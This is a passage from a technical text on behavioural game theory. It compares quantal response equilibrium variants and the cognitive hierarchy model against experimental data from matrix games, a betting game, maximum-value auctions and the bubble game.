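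An extra parameter can never worsen a model's best fit, so a small improvement in log-likelihood may be due to chance. If the simpler model is a special case of the other and is true, then in large samples twice the improvement follows a chi-squared distribution. With one extra parameter, the improvement must exceed 1.92 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. This test can compare QRE with HQRE, because QRE is an HQRE in which λ has no spread, and the cognitive hierarchy with TQRE, because the hierarchy is the limit of TQRE as the step size γ grows. It cannot compare QRE with the hierarchy, because neither is a special case of the other.

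QRE has one parameter, λ, and the hierarchy has one, the average number of thinking steps, τ. For HQRE, Rogers and colleagues assumed that λ is uniformly distributed over an interval and estimated the interval's midpoint and width. For TQRE, they used the version with parameters τ and γ, in which the values of λ are evenly spaced and the levels follow a Poisson distribution.

### Results for the matrix games

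The table shows the negative log likelihoods, first with the same parameters for all 17 games and then with separate parameters for each game.

| Model | Same parameters for all games | Separate parameters for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,329.0 | 1,329.0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1,239.3 | 1,103.2 |
| QRE | 1,192.0 | 1,134.1 |
| HQRE | 1,183.0 | 1,132.3 |
| TQRE | 1,164.4 | 1,093.0 |

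A model that repeated the observed frequencies would score 1,054.6, the best possible score for any model of these frequencies. The differences between the models are statistically clear but small. With the same parameters for all games, TQRE gives the action a subject chose a probability of 0.38 on a geometric average, compared with 0.37 for QRE, 0.36 for the hierarchy and 0.33 for random choice. Repeating the observed frequencies would give 0.42.

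The hierarchy fits 31 points better than QRE when each game has its own parameter, but 47 points worse when all games share one. This is because a small change in τ can abruptly change the best response of a whole level, so a different τ for each game can produce very different patterns of play. The estimates of τ range from 0 in two games to 13.9 in another. If the number of thinking steps were a stable trait, the estimates for the same people should not vary this much.

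The hierarchy's shared estimate of τ is 0.53, which would mean that 59 per cent of subjects chose at random. In TQRE, where players at higher levels can also make errors, the estimate is 1.57 and the random share falls to 21 per cent. This supports the explanation that τ is low in the hierarchy because all errors are treated as the choices of level 0 players.

QRE's λ is more stable. Twelve of its 17 estimates lie between 0.05 and 0.18, and the shared estimate is 0.10. But three others are 0.03, 0.42 and 0.98, and in two games the best λ is infinite, meaning Nash equilibrium fits best. Allowing a separate λ for each game adds 16 parameters and improves the fit by 58 points, when about 13 would be significant. The subjects and the currency were the same throughout, so neither can explain the changes in λ.

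With shared parameters, QRE and the hierarchy both assign too much probability to rare actions and too little to common ones. A straight line fitted to the observed and predicted frequencies explains 56 per cent of the variation for QRE and 46 per cent for the hierarchy.

All of these scores measure how well a model fits the data used to estimate it, which favours flexible models. Wright and Leyton-Brown, whose ten data sets included these matrix games, found that a model's rank by fit matched its rank by prediction of new data only 45 per cent of the time. Particular caution is therefore needed with the hierarchy's strong results with separate parameters.

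### Differences in λ when beliefs are correct

HQRE does not fit significantly better than QRE in any single matrix game. Its largest improvement, in the first of Stahl and Wilson's games, is 1.0 point of log likelihood. This is below both the usual significance threshold of 1.92 points and the exact one of about 1.35, which is lower because the width of the interval cannot be negative. With shared parameters, HQRE improves the fit by 9.1 points, which is significant at the 0.1 per cent level but reduces the negative log likelihood by less than 1 per cent.

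One game with 74 choices provides little information about how much λ varies. Suppose λ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.24, and the three actions in a game have expected payoffs of 20, 10 and 0. People then choose them 68, 22 and 10 per cent of the time. A single λ of about 0.10 predicts 67, 24 and 9 per cent. With 74 subjects, this difference gives HQRE an average advantage of only 0.2 points beyond what chance would produce. Raising that advantage to 1.92 would take more than 700 subjects. The results for single games are therefore compatible with λ varying a great deal between people.

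Combining the games helps because their payoff differences vary. *Homogeneity Bias* explains that the single λ that matches a mixed population changes with the size of the payoff difference. One distribution of λ can therefore fit several games that would each require a different single λ. But HQRE recovers only 9 of the 58 points that QRE gains from a separate λ for each game, so most of the instability in λ has some other cause.

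The uniform distribution may understate the heterogeneity. The shared estimate spreads λ evenly from 0 to 0.24, the widest range possible for a uniform distribution with a midpoint of 0.12. A population with many random players and a few very responsive ones would have a larger spread. Rogers and colleagues fitted a mixture of random and responsive players only in the two games where the best λ is infinite, and the estimated share of random players in those games was zero. They did not try such a mixture on the combined games.

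They also added up the choices of all subjects in each game, which discards who made each choice. Most of the 74 people played all 17 games, and if λ is a stable trait, the same people should consistently favour the better actions. An analyst could test this by calculating the probability of each person's whole set of choices at every λ and then averaging over the distribution of λ. This would test heterogeneity much more directly than comparing frequencies.

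Wright and Leyton-Brown provide indirect evidence by comparing quantal versions of the cognitive hierarchy in which every level above 0 has the same λ with versions in which each level has its own. Both predicted choices in new games about equally well. Once a model lets people differ in how many steps they think, also letting λ differ between levels seems to add little. The comparison does not address differences in λ among people at the same level.

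### A game that QRE fits and the hierarchy does not

QRE and the hierarchy differ by five points or more in only five of the 17 games, although Rogers and colleagues expected the models to make very different predictions. One of those five is game 8 from Stahl and Wilson. The first three columns of numbers show a player's own payoff.

| Player's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C | Observed | QRE | Hierarchy |
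|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium, but thinking in steps rarely leads there. Against a random opponent, B earns 56 points on average, C earns 49 and A earns 40, so level 1 players choose B. Level 2 players choose C only if τ is between about 0.46 and 0.54, and in that range they make up less than a tenth of the population. They choose B at lower values of τ and A at higher values. Since only 20 per cent of subjects chose B, the hierarchy fits best with τ = 0, which makes everyone a level 0 player.

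QRE fits well if λ is about 1. Rogers and colleagues estimate it at 1.05 in one table and 0.98 in another. In that equilibrium, the expected payoffs of A, B and C are 48.6, 49.4 and 50.3 points. These are so close that only a high λ can make C much more common than the other actions. At the shared estimate of λ = 0.10, QRE predicts that 42 per cent of people will choose B and only 34 per cent C, which fits hardly better than random choice.

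Subjects might also have chosen C simply out of caution, since it always yields at least 43 points, whereas B can yield 27 and A can yield 11. A cautious person could choose C without forming any belief about the opponent. Given the observed frequencies, B would have earned 2.3 points more than C on average, although this difference is within sampling error. QRE's good fit in this game is therefore only weak evidence that subjects were responding to correct beliefs.

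### Duplicate actions

The hierarchy does better in a version of matching pennies where Row has two copies of "down" and Column has two copies of "right". Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right | Column plays right (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays down** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| **Row plays down (copy)** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |

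The copies make no strategic difference. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays up half the time and Column plays left a fifth of the time. Each can divide the rest between the copies in any way. In the experiment, 78 per cent of Row players chose up and 71 per cent of Column players chose left. The hierarchy predicts 73 and 50 per cent with its best-fitting τ, while QRE predicts 51 and 33 per cent with its best-fitting λ. The negative log likelihood is 58.4 for the hierarchy and 71.7 for QRE, compared with 81.3 for random choice.

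Part of QRE's failure comes from a flaw in the logit rule that economists call the red bus, blue bus problem. If a player has only two actions and they have the same expected payoff, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If one of them is listed twice, its two copies together get two thirds. More generally, duplicating an action doubles the odds of choosing it or its copy. But a commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking the bus should not become more likely to take the bus because half the buses have been painted blue.

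Under the private-disturbance interpretation, this happens because the logit rule gives each label its own independent disturbance, so an action with two labels has two chances of a favourable draw. Independent disturbances make sense for two different actions with the same payoff, but not for one action listed twice. The usual remedy is a nested choice, where people first choose between car and bus and then choose the bus's colour. HQRE and SQRE have the same flaw as QRE because every type follows the logit rule.

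Treating the copies as one action would solve only part of the problem here. With λ still at its estimate of 0.12, QRE would predict 73 per cent for up, close to the observed 78 per cent, but only 37 per cent for left. Given Row players' choices, left earned Column 12.2 points on average and right earned 17.8. Most Column players therefore chose left, the worse action, and the gap is about four times its standard error. HQRE cannot produce this result with any distribution of λ.

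The hierarchy can explain why Column players favour left. Level 0 players choose each label with equal probability, so a level 0 Row player plays one of the two copies of down two thirds of the time. This makes left the best response for a level 1 Column player, who would have been indifferent without the copy. The duplicate helps the hierarchy for the same reason that it hurts QRE, which is that players in both models respond to labels. But the hierarchy cannot raise the share of Column players choosing left above about 52 per cent, well below the observed 71 per cent.

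Another game adds a second copy of Row's joker to a card game that Barry O'Neill designed in 1987. In O'Neill's experiment, where Row had one joker, Row players chose it 36 per cent of the time. Here they chose the two copies only 14 per cent of the time in total. Subjects seem to have avoided the duplicated action, although the logit rule predicts that a copy makes an action more common. Nash equilibrium and QRE both predict 40 per cent. The hierarchy comes closer, predicting 23 per cent at its shared estimate of τ.

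### The betting game

In the betting game, a random draw picks one of four equally likely states, A to D, and each player receives partial information about the state. Both then decide whether to bet. If both bet, they receive the following payoffs.

| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either refuses, they play another game worth 36 points to each on average. In earlier versions of the experiment, by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat and by Ylva Sovik, people who refused usually had nothing else to play. Rogers and colleagues added the second game so that subjects would not bet merely to take part in something with an uncertain outcome.

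Player 1 learns only whether the state is in the pair A and B or in the pair C and D. Player 2 learns the exact state if it is A or D, but cannot tell B from C. Fully rational players who know that others are rational will never end up betting against each other:

1. In state A, player 2 would get 3 points from a bet instead of 36, and so refuses.
2. If player 1 knows that the state is A or B, a bet can therefore take place only in B, where player 1 would get 7. Player 1 refuses.
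3. If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, a bet can take place only in C, where player 2 would get 15. Player 2 refuses.
4. If player 1 knows that the state is C or D, a bet can take place only in D, where player 1 would get 19. Player 1 refuses.

Player 2 is willing to bet in D, but player 1 never accepts. This is an example of a general result, sometimes called the Groucho Marx theorem, that a person should not accept a bet that a well-informed opponent is willing to make. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved it in 1982.

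Subjects did bet, as in the earlier experiments. The table shows how often they bet, how often each model predicts they would, and a player's expected gain from betting, given how often the other side actually bet.

| What the player knows | A | A or B | B or C | C or D | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who has this information | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected gain from betting, in points | −9.4 | −5.6 | −0.5 | −4.0 | 6.2 |
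| Observed betting | 5.5% | 28.5% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 96.7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 2.3% | 16.3% | 38.0% | 60.4% | 97.7% |
| QRE and HQRE | 12.9% | 24.7% | 46.7% | 37.1% | 78.7% |
| TQRE | 4.8% | 19.1% | 50.9% | 43.4% | 95.2% |

People made a bet less often the more it would cost them, as the quantal response models assume. The negative log likelihood is 1,024.3 for TQRE, 1,051.8 for both QRE and HQRE, 1,073.5 for the hierarchy, and 1,282.3 for random choice.

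Each additional level in the hierarchy takes one more step of the argument. Level 1 players bet except when they know the state is A. At the estimated τ of 3.09, level 2 players also refuse when they know the state is A or B, level 3 players refuse when they know it is B or C, and level 4 players refuse when they know it is C or D. More people should therefore bet when they know the state is C or D than when they know it is B or C. The observed rates are nearly equal, but slightly higher for B or C.

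QRE is about right in these middle cases but predicts too many errors in A and D, where player 2 knows the state. In D, a bet earns player 2 an extra 15 points only if player 1 also bets, which QRE predicts will happen 37 per cent of the time. The expected gain is therefore 5.6 points, and at the estimated λ of 0.23, QRE predicts that only 79 per cent of players will bet.

HQRE does no better, and its estimated spread in λ is exactly zero. Adding people with a low λ would bring the predicted rate of betting in D, which is already too low, closer to 50 per cent. No other distribution of λ would solve the problem either. The stakes are similar in D, where betting gains 6.2 points, and in A or B, where it loses 5.6. If both roles have the same mix of people and everyone has correct beliefs, the error rates should therefore be close. But subjects made the wrong choice only 3 per cent of the time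 in D and 28 per cent of the time in A or B.

TQRE explains the difference by false beliefs. Its estimates, τ = 2.34 and γ = 1.1, imply that a tenth of the players choose at random and the rest respond sharply to payoffs. Nearly all of these responsive players make the right choice in A and D. Level 1 players think that their opponent bets at random, so if the state is A or B, they expect a bet to gain them half a point on average, and 63 per cent of them bet. If the state is B or C, they expect to gain 1.5 points, and 84 per cent bet. TQRE can therefore predict more betting in B or C than in C or D, which the hierarchy cannot do because all its level 1 players take any bet that looks profitable.

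A and D may have been easier partly because player 2 can make the right choice in those states without considering what player 1 knows, and not only because of the size of the expected gain. A person who recognises obvious choices but is confused by the others would also make few errors in A and D and many elsewhere, whether or not they underestimate their opponent. TQRE's parameter estimates also differ considerably between the two parts of the experiment. The estimate of γ is 0.11 in the matrix games and ten times higher in the betting game, although the same people played both for the same currency.

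Betting declined only slowly over the 25 rounds. Allowing τ to rise with experience improved the hierarchy's fit by about 12 points, while a similar trend in λ improved QRE's fit by less. Subjects had many opportunities to correct false beliefs, so the persistence of betting is a problem for the argument that repeated play should lead to HQRE. Subjects' initial error rates were lower than in the study by Sonsino and colleagues, where the stakes were only about 2.4 cents a round and about a fifth of those who knew the state made the wrong choice in early rounds.

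### Inferring beliefs from choices

Rogers and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the rationality of others in at least some games. They did not ask subjects what they expected, so the conclusion depends on TQRE fitting better than the models with correct beliefs. In the matrix games, with shared parameters, TQRE fits 18.5 points better than HQRE. Both models have two parameters, but they differ in the distribution of λ (uniform in HQRE, Poisson in TQRE) as well as in beliefs. Fitting HQRE with the Poisson distribution would have shown how much of the improvement comes from beliefs alone.

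With separate parameters, TQRE fits better than QRE in 13 of the 17 matrix games, equally well in one and worse in three. It can fit worse because the estimated version of TQRE does not contain QRE as a special case. TQRE fits significantly better than the hierarchy in only two games. One of these is game 8, where TQRE still fits five points worse than QRE.

The clearest evidence of false beliefs comes from patterns that correct beliefs cannot produce, such as the Column players who chose left in matching pennies and the different error rates in the betting game. But we cannot tell from these patterns which false beliefs people held. Column players might have chosen left because they expected Row to pick a label at random, or because they were drawn to the only column without a copy. Measured beliefs, such as those Goeree and Louis collected, could help separate these explanations.

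Rogers and colleagues estimated only special cases of SQRE, so the experiment did not test its general form either. The frequencies they used could not have identified much more. The 17 matrix games provide 43 independent frequencies, counting each role separately in the asymmetric games, but a general SQRE requires a distribution of λ and, for every value of λ, a belief about the whole distribution of λ among the other players.

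## Auctions, speculative bubbles and sequential games

Rogers and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and had to combine their matrix games to find that λ varies between people. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, instead estimated a separate λ for each subject. Moinas and Pouget (2013), in *The Bubble Game*, compared HQRE with a form of SQRE in a market for a worthless asset. Players in both experiments have private information, so they can hold kinds of false belief that cannot arise in a matrix game.

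### Overbidding in maximum-value auctions

Two bidders each receive a private signal, drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 10. They bid for an object worth the larger of the two signals to the winner. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, both bid their own signal. Bidding less does not reduce the price a bidder pays for winning, and it can lose an object worth more than that price.

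In 2010, Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle reported much higher bids. More than a quarter of their subjects bid $100 or more at least once for an object worth at most $10. To test whether false beliefs about opponents were responsible, they had subjects bid again against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. People who had overbid because they misjudged their opponents should have changed their bids, but the median bid was $7 both times. Ivanov and colleagues took this as evidence against explanations based on limited strategic thinking.

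Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 Caltech students. In each phase, each student bid once for each of the 11 signals, and they learned no results until the end. Nobody bid more than $200, but overbidding was still common. Median bids stayed at about 3 to 5 for all signals below 5 and were slightly above the signal for higher ones. The overall median bid rose from 5.1 in the first phase to 6.0 against the computer.

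Quantal response can produce overbidding because bidding too high often costs nothing. Suppose a bidder has a signal of 2 and the opponent bids their own signal. Bidding 2 and bidding 8 both earn $0.27 on average, because the extra wins from bidding 8 come at a price equal to the object's value. Bidding 0 earns only $0.09. A noisy bidder will therefore bid too high much more often than too low. But if the opponent bids 3 more than their signal, bidding 8 loses $1.23 on average, while bidding 2 never wins and so earns nothing. An equilibrium has to balance these effects, since overbidding is free only if the opponent doesn't overbid.

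Random bidders also give others a reason to overbid. Their bids don't depend on their signals, so the best response is to bid the object's average value given one's own signal, which is 5 for a signal of 0 and 10 for a signal of 10.

### Different λ or different beliefs

To estimate HQRE, Camerer and colleagues used the shortcut of treating the observed choices as players' beliefs, and for each subject they found the λ that made that subject's 11 bids most probable.

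They also combined quantal response with two kinds of false belief. A "cursed" bidder knows how often opponents make each bid but partly ignores the connection between bids and signals, and so gives too little weight to the fact that a low bid suggests a low signal. The parameter χ measures this neglect, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the level-k version, bidders take up to three steps of reasoning and respond noisily to bidders one level below them. The levels follow a truncated Poisson distribution.

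| Model | Free parameters | Negative log likelihood | Akaike criterion | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 1 | 1,447.8 | 2,897.6 | 0.40 |
| QRE with cursed beliefs | 2 | 1,440.4 | 2,884.8 | 0.41 |
| QRE with level-k beliefs | 2 | 1,346.3 | 2,696.6 | 0.51 |
| HQRE | 46 | 1,317.6 | 2,727.2 | 0.54 |
| HQRE with cursed beliefs | 47 | 1,289.7 | 2,673.4 | 0.58 |
| HQRE with level-k beliefs | 47 | 1,280.9 | 2,655.8 | 0.59 |

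Relative fit is 0 for random bidding and 1 for a model that exactly matches the observed frequencies. The Akaike criterion adds a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better.

Letting λ vary across players adds 45 parameters to QRE and improves its log likelihood by 130 points, where an improvement of about 31 would be statistically significant. The middle half of the estimated λ values lies between 3.4 and 8.7 per dollar. HQRE also reproduces the pattern of median bids without assuming that players hold false beliefs.

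The evidence that λ varies is less clear once beliefs can vary too. Level-k beliefs with a single λ improve the fit by 101 points with one extra parameter, and both the Akaike criterion and the stricter Bayesian one favour this model over HQRE. However, the comparison penalises HQRE heavily because it counts 46 separate λ values as parameters, whereas in the original theory λ follows a distribution that might need only two parameters. Fitting such a distribution to each person's whole set of bids would have been a fairer test.

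Adding false beliefs to HQRE improves the fit significantly, but less than letting λ vary does. The estimated χ is only 0.2. Level-k beliefs fit significantly better than correct beliefs but not significantly better than cursed ones. When Camerer and colleagues compared the three heterogeneous models for each subject, they could assign only 15 of the 46 subjects to one of them: 8 to cursed beliefs, 5 to correct beliefs and 2 to level-k. Eleven bids per subject are too few to show what most subjects believed.

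### Bidding against oneself

The second phase is a better test of beliefs, since subjects could see the bids the computer would use. HQRE does not predict that overbidding will disappear, because people with a low λ respond little to any change in the opponent. People who bid their signals in the first phase also now face an opponent who does the same, so they lose nothing by overbidding.

Camerer and colleagues forecast each subject's second-phase bids using the λ from the first phase. They compared the forecasts with a model in which subjects respond almost perfectly to their own earlier bids. HQRE did far better for 36 of the 46 subjects, and the two models were close for the other 10. But the near-perfect model is a weak benchmark, because it did worse than random bidding for all 36 of those subjects. Its log likelihoods for them ranged from −60 to −513, while random bidding would have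 a log likelihood of −39 per subject. The HQRE forecasts ranged from −28 to −63, so at least one was also worse than random. HQRE also forecast higher median bids than subjects made when their signals were high.

The data from Ivanov and colleagues, with 108 subjects, show why λ has to vary. If everyone has the same λ, its best estimate is exactly zero, because about 2 per cent of the bids were for $1,000,000, the maximum. Such a bid would lose over $11,000 on average from ties alone, so even a tiny positive λ makes it almost impossible. *Homogeneity Bias* describes the same bias towards the lowest λ in two-action games. With separate values of λ, relative fit is 0.56, and level-k beliefs raise it to 0.61.

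The lowest λ values in these data may overstate how careless subjects were. Those who finished with a loss still received their show-up fee, so a million-dollar bid cost them far less than the calculation assumes.

### Trading in a worthless asset

In the bubble game, up to three traders can buy an asset that they all know will never pay anything. Each starts with 1 euro. The first price is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on. A trader who buys offers the asset to the next trader at ten times the price. An outside financier covers any cost above 1 euro and takes a proportional share of the proceeds, so the stakes are the same at every price. A trader who refuses keeps 1 euro, one who buys and resells gets 10, and one who buys but can't resell gets nothing.

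Traders don't know their place in the sequence but can learn something about it from the price. If the first price cannot exceed a cap K, a trader offered a price of 100 times K must be last and should refuse. The previous trader should expect this and refuse too, and the same reasoning rules out buying at every lower price.

Without a cap, no trader can be certain of being last. A trader offered a price of 1 or 10 cannot be last, and at any higher price the chance of being last is 4/7. If everyone else buys, buying at a higher price is worth 10 × 3/7, or about 4.3 euros on average, so a bubble is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone refusing to buy is also an equilibrium.

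Moinas and Pouget ran the game with 234 business students in Toulouse, who each made one decision. The cap on the first price was 1 for 60 students, 100 for 54 and 10,000 for 63, and the other 57 had no cap. Only 3 of the 29 students who knew they were last bought the asset. Among students offered a price of 1 or 10, 77 per cent of those with a cap and all of those without one bought it. At higher prices, 54 per cent of those without a cap bought it. Students were more likely to buy when they were less likely to be last and when it took more steps of reasoning to rule out buying. Speculation persisted when other subjects played five times and when executive MBA students played.

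QRE explains this pattern as an accumulation of small errors. Moinas and Pouget estimated λ at about 0.3 per euro. At this value, with a cap of 1, a trader offered a price of 100 buys with probability 0.43. A trader offered 10 can therefore expect 4.3 euros from buying, and buys with probability 0.73. A trader offered 1 can expect 7.3 euros and buys with probability 0.87. The increase in buying at lower prices is realistic, but the predicted 43 per cent at a price of 100 is far above the 10 per cent of students who bought when they knew they were last.

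### The form of SQRE in the bubble game

In *Supplement to "The Bubble Game"*, Moinas and Pouget (2013) write a trader's λ as the sum of two parts. The basic part is uniformly distributed, with mean Λ and width ε, and everyone knows its distribution. The other part is γs, where s is the trader's number of thinking steps, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ. A trader ignores everyone who takes more than s − θ steps, and θ was 1 in the main estimates. This version of SQRE contains the other models as special cases.

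| Model | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| TQRE | Λ = 0 and ε = 0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Λ = 0, ε = 0 and γ grows without limit |
| HQRE | τ = 0 |
| QRE | τ = 0 and ε = 0 |

In this version, traders' beliefs can be wrong only because they ignore people who think further than they do, so the estimates test only one kind of subjective belief.

QRE fit the combined data better than the cognitive hierarchy model (p = 0.01), mostly because of the treatment without a cap. There, a level 1 trader expects the next trader to buy half the time, so buying at a high price seems worth 10 × 3/7 × 1/2, or 2.1 euros. The trader buys, and so does everyone at a higher level. The hierarchy model therefore predicts the same rate of buying at every price, which is 70 per cent at the estimated τ of 0.5. In QRE, traders buy less often at high prices because they have less to gain.

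HQRE fit better than both QRE and TQRE, so letting λ vary across players improved the fit more than adding truncated beliefs did. Moinas and Pouget also estimated the broader SQRE model. Their estimate of τ was zero in the treatments with caps of 100 and 10,000, which reduces SQRE to HQRE. In the other two treatments, τ was small and SQRE did not fit significantly better than HQRE. Each student made only one choice between two actions, so the data contain no direct evidence of stable differences in λ.

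The treatment without a cap also provides no information about how many types people leave out, because a cognitive hierarchy predicts the same rate of buying there for every positive θ, as Moinas and Pouget show in the supplement.

They also tested Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which people group several situations and know only the average behaviour across the group. Suppose the cap is 1, λ is 1 and traders group all three prices together. Traders offered 1 or 10 almost always buy, and those offered 100 buy 27 per cent of the time. A trader offered 10 therefore expects the next trader to buy 76 per cent of the time, the average over the three prices.

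The best version divided prices into two groups, those at which a trader cannot be last and all others. It fit less well than HQRE overall but significantly better in the treatment without a cap. Its estimates of λ were also more stable across treatments than those for HQRE, which ranged from 0.4 to 2.3.

### Uncertainty about other traders

In the January 2012 working paper of *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget named three drivers of speculation: quantal responses, analogy-based expectations and uncertainty about other traders' rationality. By the July revision, they had dropped uncertainty from the list, and the published abstract does not mention it either. Between January and July, they also changed their description of heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium (HQRE) from a model in which people do not know exactly how rational others are to one in which payoff responsiveness varies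 across people.

HQRE was the best version of SQRE in both papers, but the later paper's description is more accurate. Traders in HQRE are uncertain about the next trader's λ, but only the average chance of reselling affects their choices, even if they dislike risk. The estimates are therefore evidence that λ differs across traders, but not that uncertainty about others has a separate effect.

### When players move in turn

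In the bubble game, each trader decides only once, so a trader could not use information about an earlier trader's λ. In many other sequential games, the same player moves more than once. An early mistake then suggests that the player has a low λ, and other players can expect more mistakes from that player.

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) extended QRE to sequential games by treating each player as a team of agents, one for each point where the player might move. Each agent responds noisily to expected payoffs and takes into account that later agents will do the same. If everyone has the same known λ, past moves reveal nothing about it. If λ varies, a researcher has to decide whether a player keeps the same λ throughout the game.

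A simple example shows the difference. Player 1 chooses between 20 points and nothing. Player 2 sees the choice and either takes 15 points or bets that player 1 will choose the 20 points when offered the same options again. Player 2 gets 20 points if the bet is right and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier examples, half the people have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2. People with λ = 0 choose the 20 points half the time, and those with λ = 0.2 do so 98 per cent of the time.

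| Assumption about λ | Player 1's first choice | Chance that the second is correct | Average value of the bet | Chance that a player 2 with λ = 0.2 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for each decision | Either | 0.74 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Same λ throughout | Correct | 0.82 | 16.4 | 0.57 |
| Same λ throughout | Wrong | 0.52 | 10.3 | 0.28 |

Drawing a new λ for each decision is the simplest way to combine HQRE with McKelvey and Palfrey's agents. Each agent counts as a separate player, so the HQRE existence proof still applies, and players can't infer anything about each other's current λ from past moves. But this treats λ as a temporary state rather than a lasting skill. It also predicts that only 6.7 per cent of people will choose wrongly both times, compared with 12.5 per cent if λ stays the same. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the same people keep making mistakes.

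If λ stays the same, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After each move, they multiply the probability of each λ by the probability that someone with that λ would have made the move, then rescale the results to add up to one. They can always do this because the logit rule gives every action a positive probability. In standard games with private information, by contrast, theorists have to add assumptions about what players believe after a move that no type should make.

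A λ that persists across a player's moves also makes the game harder to analyse. Player 1 might benefit from appearing careful or careless, so the payoff from an early move must include its effect on later beliefs. Other players also need to know how a person's later choices depend on earlier ones, which one average choice probability for each role doesn't show. They could still learn this from experience without thinking about λ, by noticing that people who choose correctly once do so again 82 per cent of the time.

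False beliefs can persist even as players watch each other, because Bayes' rule cannot give weight to types that a player ruled out from the start. In SQRE, a player who is certain of an opponent's λ never revises that belief, whatever the opponent does. A TQRE player who assumes that no one has a λ above 0.2 can watch an opponent make a long series of perfect choices and conclude only that the opponent's λ is close to 0.2.

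Sequential games provide some evidence for limited reasoning about others. In the centipede game, players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Kawagoe and Takizawa found that models of step-by-step reasoning predict behaviour better than QRE does. The bubble game with a cap of 1 has a similar structure, because each price reveals the trader's position, and Moinas and Pouget found that the cognitive hierarchy model fits better there too (p = 0.046). These comparisons do not test whether players learn about an opponent's λ. Testing that would require games where the same person moves more than once, and records of each person's choices.

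### When correct beliefs are enough

HQRE does well in the auction partly because many different bids earn nearly the same amount, so people can bid very differently even if they hold the same beliefs about their opponents. False beliefs about opponents can explain at most part of the overbidding, since most of it continued in the second phase, when subjects knew how the opponent would bid.

The bubble game without a cap is harder to explain if players have correct beliefs. About 90 per cent of the students who knew they were last refused to buy, avoiding a certain loss of 1 euro. Without a cap, 54 per cent bought at prices of 100 or more, so buying at those prices was worth 10 × 3/7 × 0.54, or 2.3 euros on average, which is 1.3 euros more than refusing. In HQRE, people choose the better action at least as often when its advantage is larger, so at least 90 per cent should have bought. If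 students in all treatments came from the same population and cared only about average earnings, no distribution of λ can explain both the 90 per cent and the 54 per cent.

Risk aversion is one possible explanation, because buying paid off less than a quarter of the time. Moinas and Pouget measured each student's risk aversion and found no significant effect on buying, but their sample was small. Another possible explanation is false beliefs, because a trader should refuse at a high price if they expect the next trader to buy less than 23 per cent of the time. TQRE doesn't produce such pessimism here, because its players overestimate the number of random traders, who buy half the time.

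Other forms of SQRE can accommodate a split between groups of traders. If traders are self-centred, those with λ = 4 may all expect buying and buy, while those with λ = 5 all expect refusal and refuse. Each group behaves as its members expect, but both are wrong about the population as a whole. The model would also allow the groups to swap roles, so it does not predict this split.

In games with private information, the most useful false beliefs to model may be about how other players' actions depend on what they observe, rather than about λ. Cursed bidders misjudge how an opponent's bid depends on the signal, and traders who group prices together misjudge how buying depends on the price. Carrillo and Palfrey found similar evidence in a game where two players, each with a private strength, choose whether to fight or compromise. Nash equilibrium predicts that they always fight, but a combination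 of cursed beliefs and QRE fits their behaviour best. SQRE does not include these mistakes, because its players know how each type behaves.

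## What players say they believe, set against each model

Goeree and Louis asked their subjects what they believed, whereas Rogers and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices. The sixteen people in each session played each two-action game for eight rounds, with a new opponent every round. In each round, subjects chose an action and moved a slider to show how likely they thought the opponent was to play A, then saw what the opponent had done. The computer paid each subject for either the game or the belief report, picked at random, so that nobody could use one task to insure against a loss in the other. Subjects received 1 euro for every 250 points.

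### Five games with the same payoff differences

Game 1 is the example used in the earlier sections. The other four games add 40 points to some or all of its payoffs. Row's payoff is listed first.

| Row's action, Column's action | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 20, 10 | 60, 10 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |
| A, B | 10, 60 | 10, 60 | 10, 100 | 10, 100 | 50, 100 |
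| B, A | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 50, 20 | 50, 60 | 50, 60 |
| B, B | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 20, 50 | 60, 50 |

Game 2 adds 40 points to Row's payoff whenever Column plays A. Game 3 keeps that change and adds 40 points to Column's payoff whenever Row plays A. Game 4 also adds 40 points to Column's payoff when Row plays B, and game 5 adds 40 points to Row's payoff when Column plays B, so every payoff in game 5 is 40 points higher than in game 1.

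These additions don't depend on the action of the player who receives them, so they give that player no reason to change actions. Suppose a Row player expects Column to play A with probability 0.3. In game 1, A is worth 13 points on average and B is worth 17. In game 2, the extra 40 points are added with probability 0.3, which raises the average value of each action by 12, so A is worth 25 and B is worth 29. In game 5, the values are 53 and 57. B is better by 4 points in all three games, so a player with λ = 0.1 chooses A with probability 0.40 in each.

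Let X be Row's extra points when Column plays A, W the extra points when Column plays B, and p again the probability that Column plays A. Both of Row's actions gain pX + (1 − p)W in expected value, so the value of A minus the value of B stays at 10(2p − 1) in all five games. By the same argument, Column's difference is 10 − 60q.

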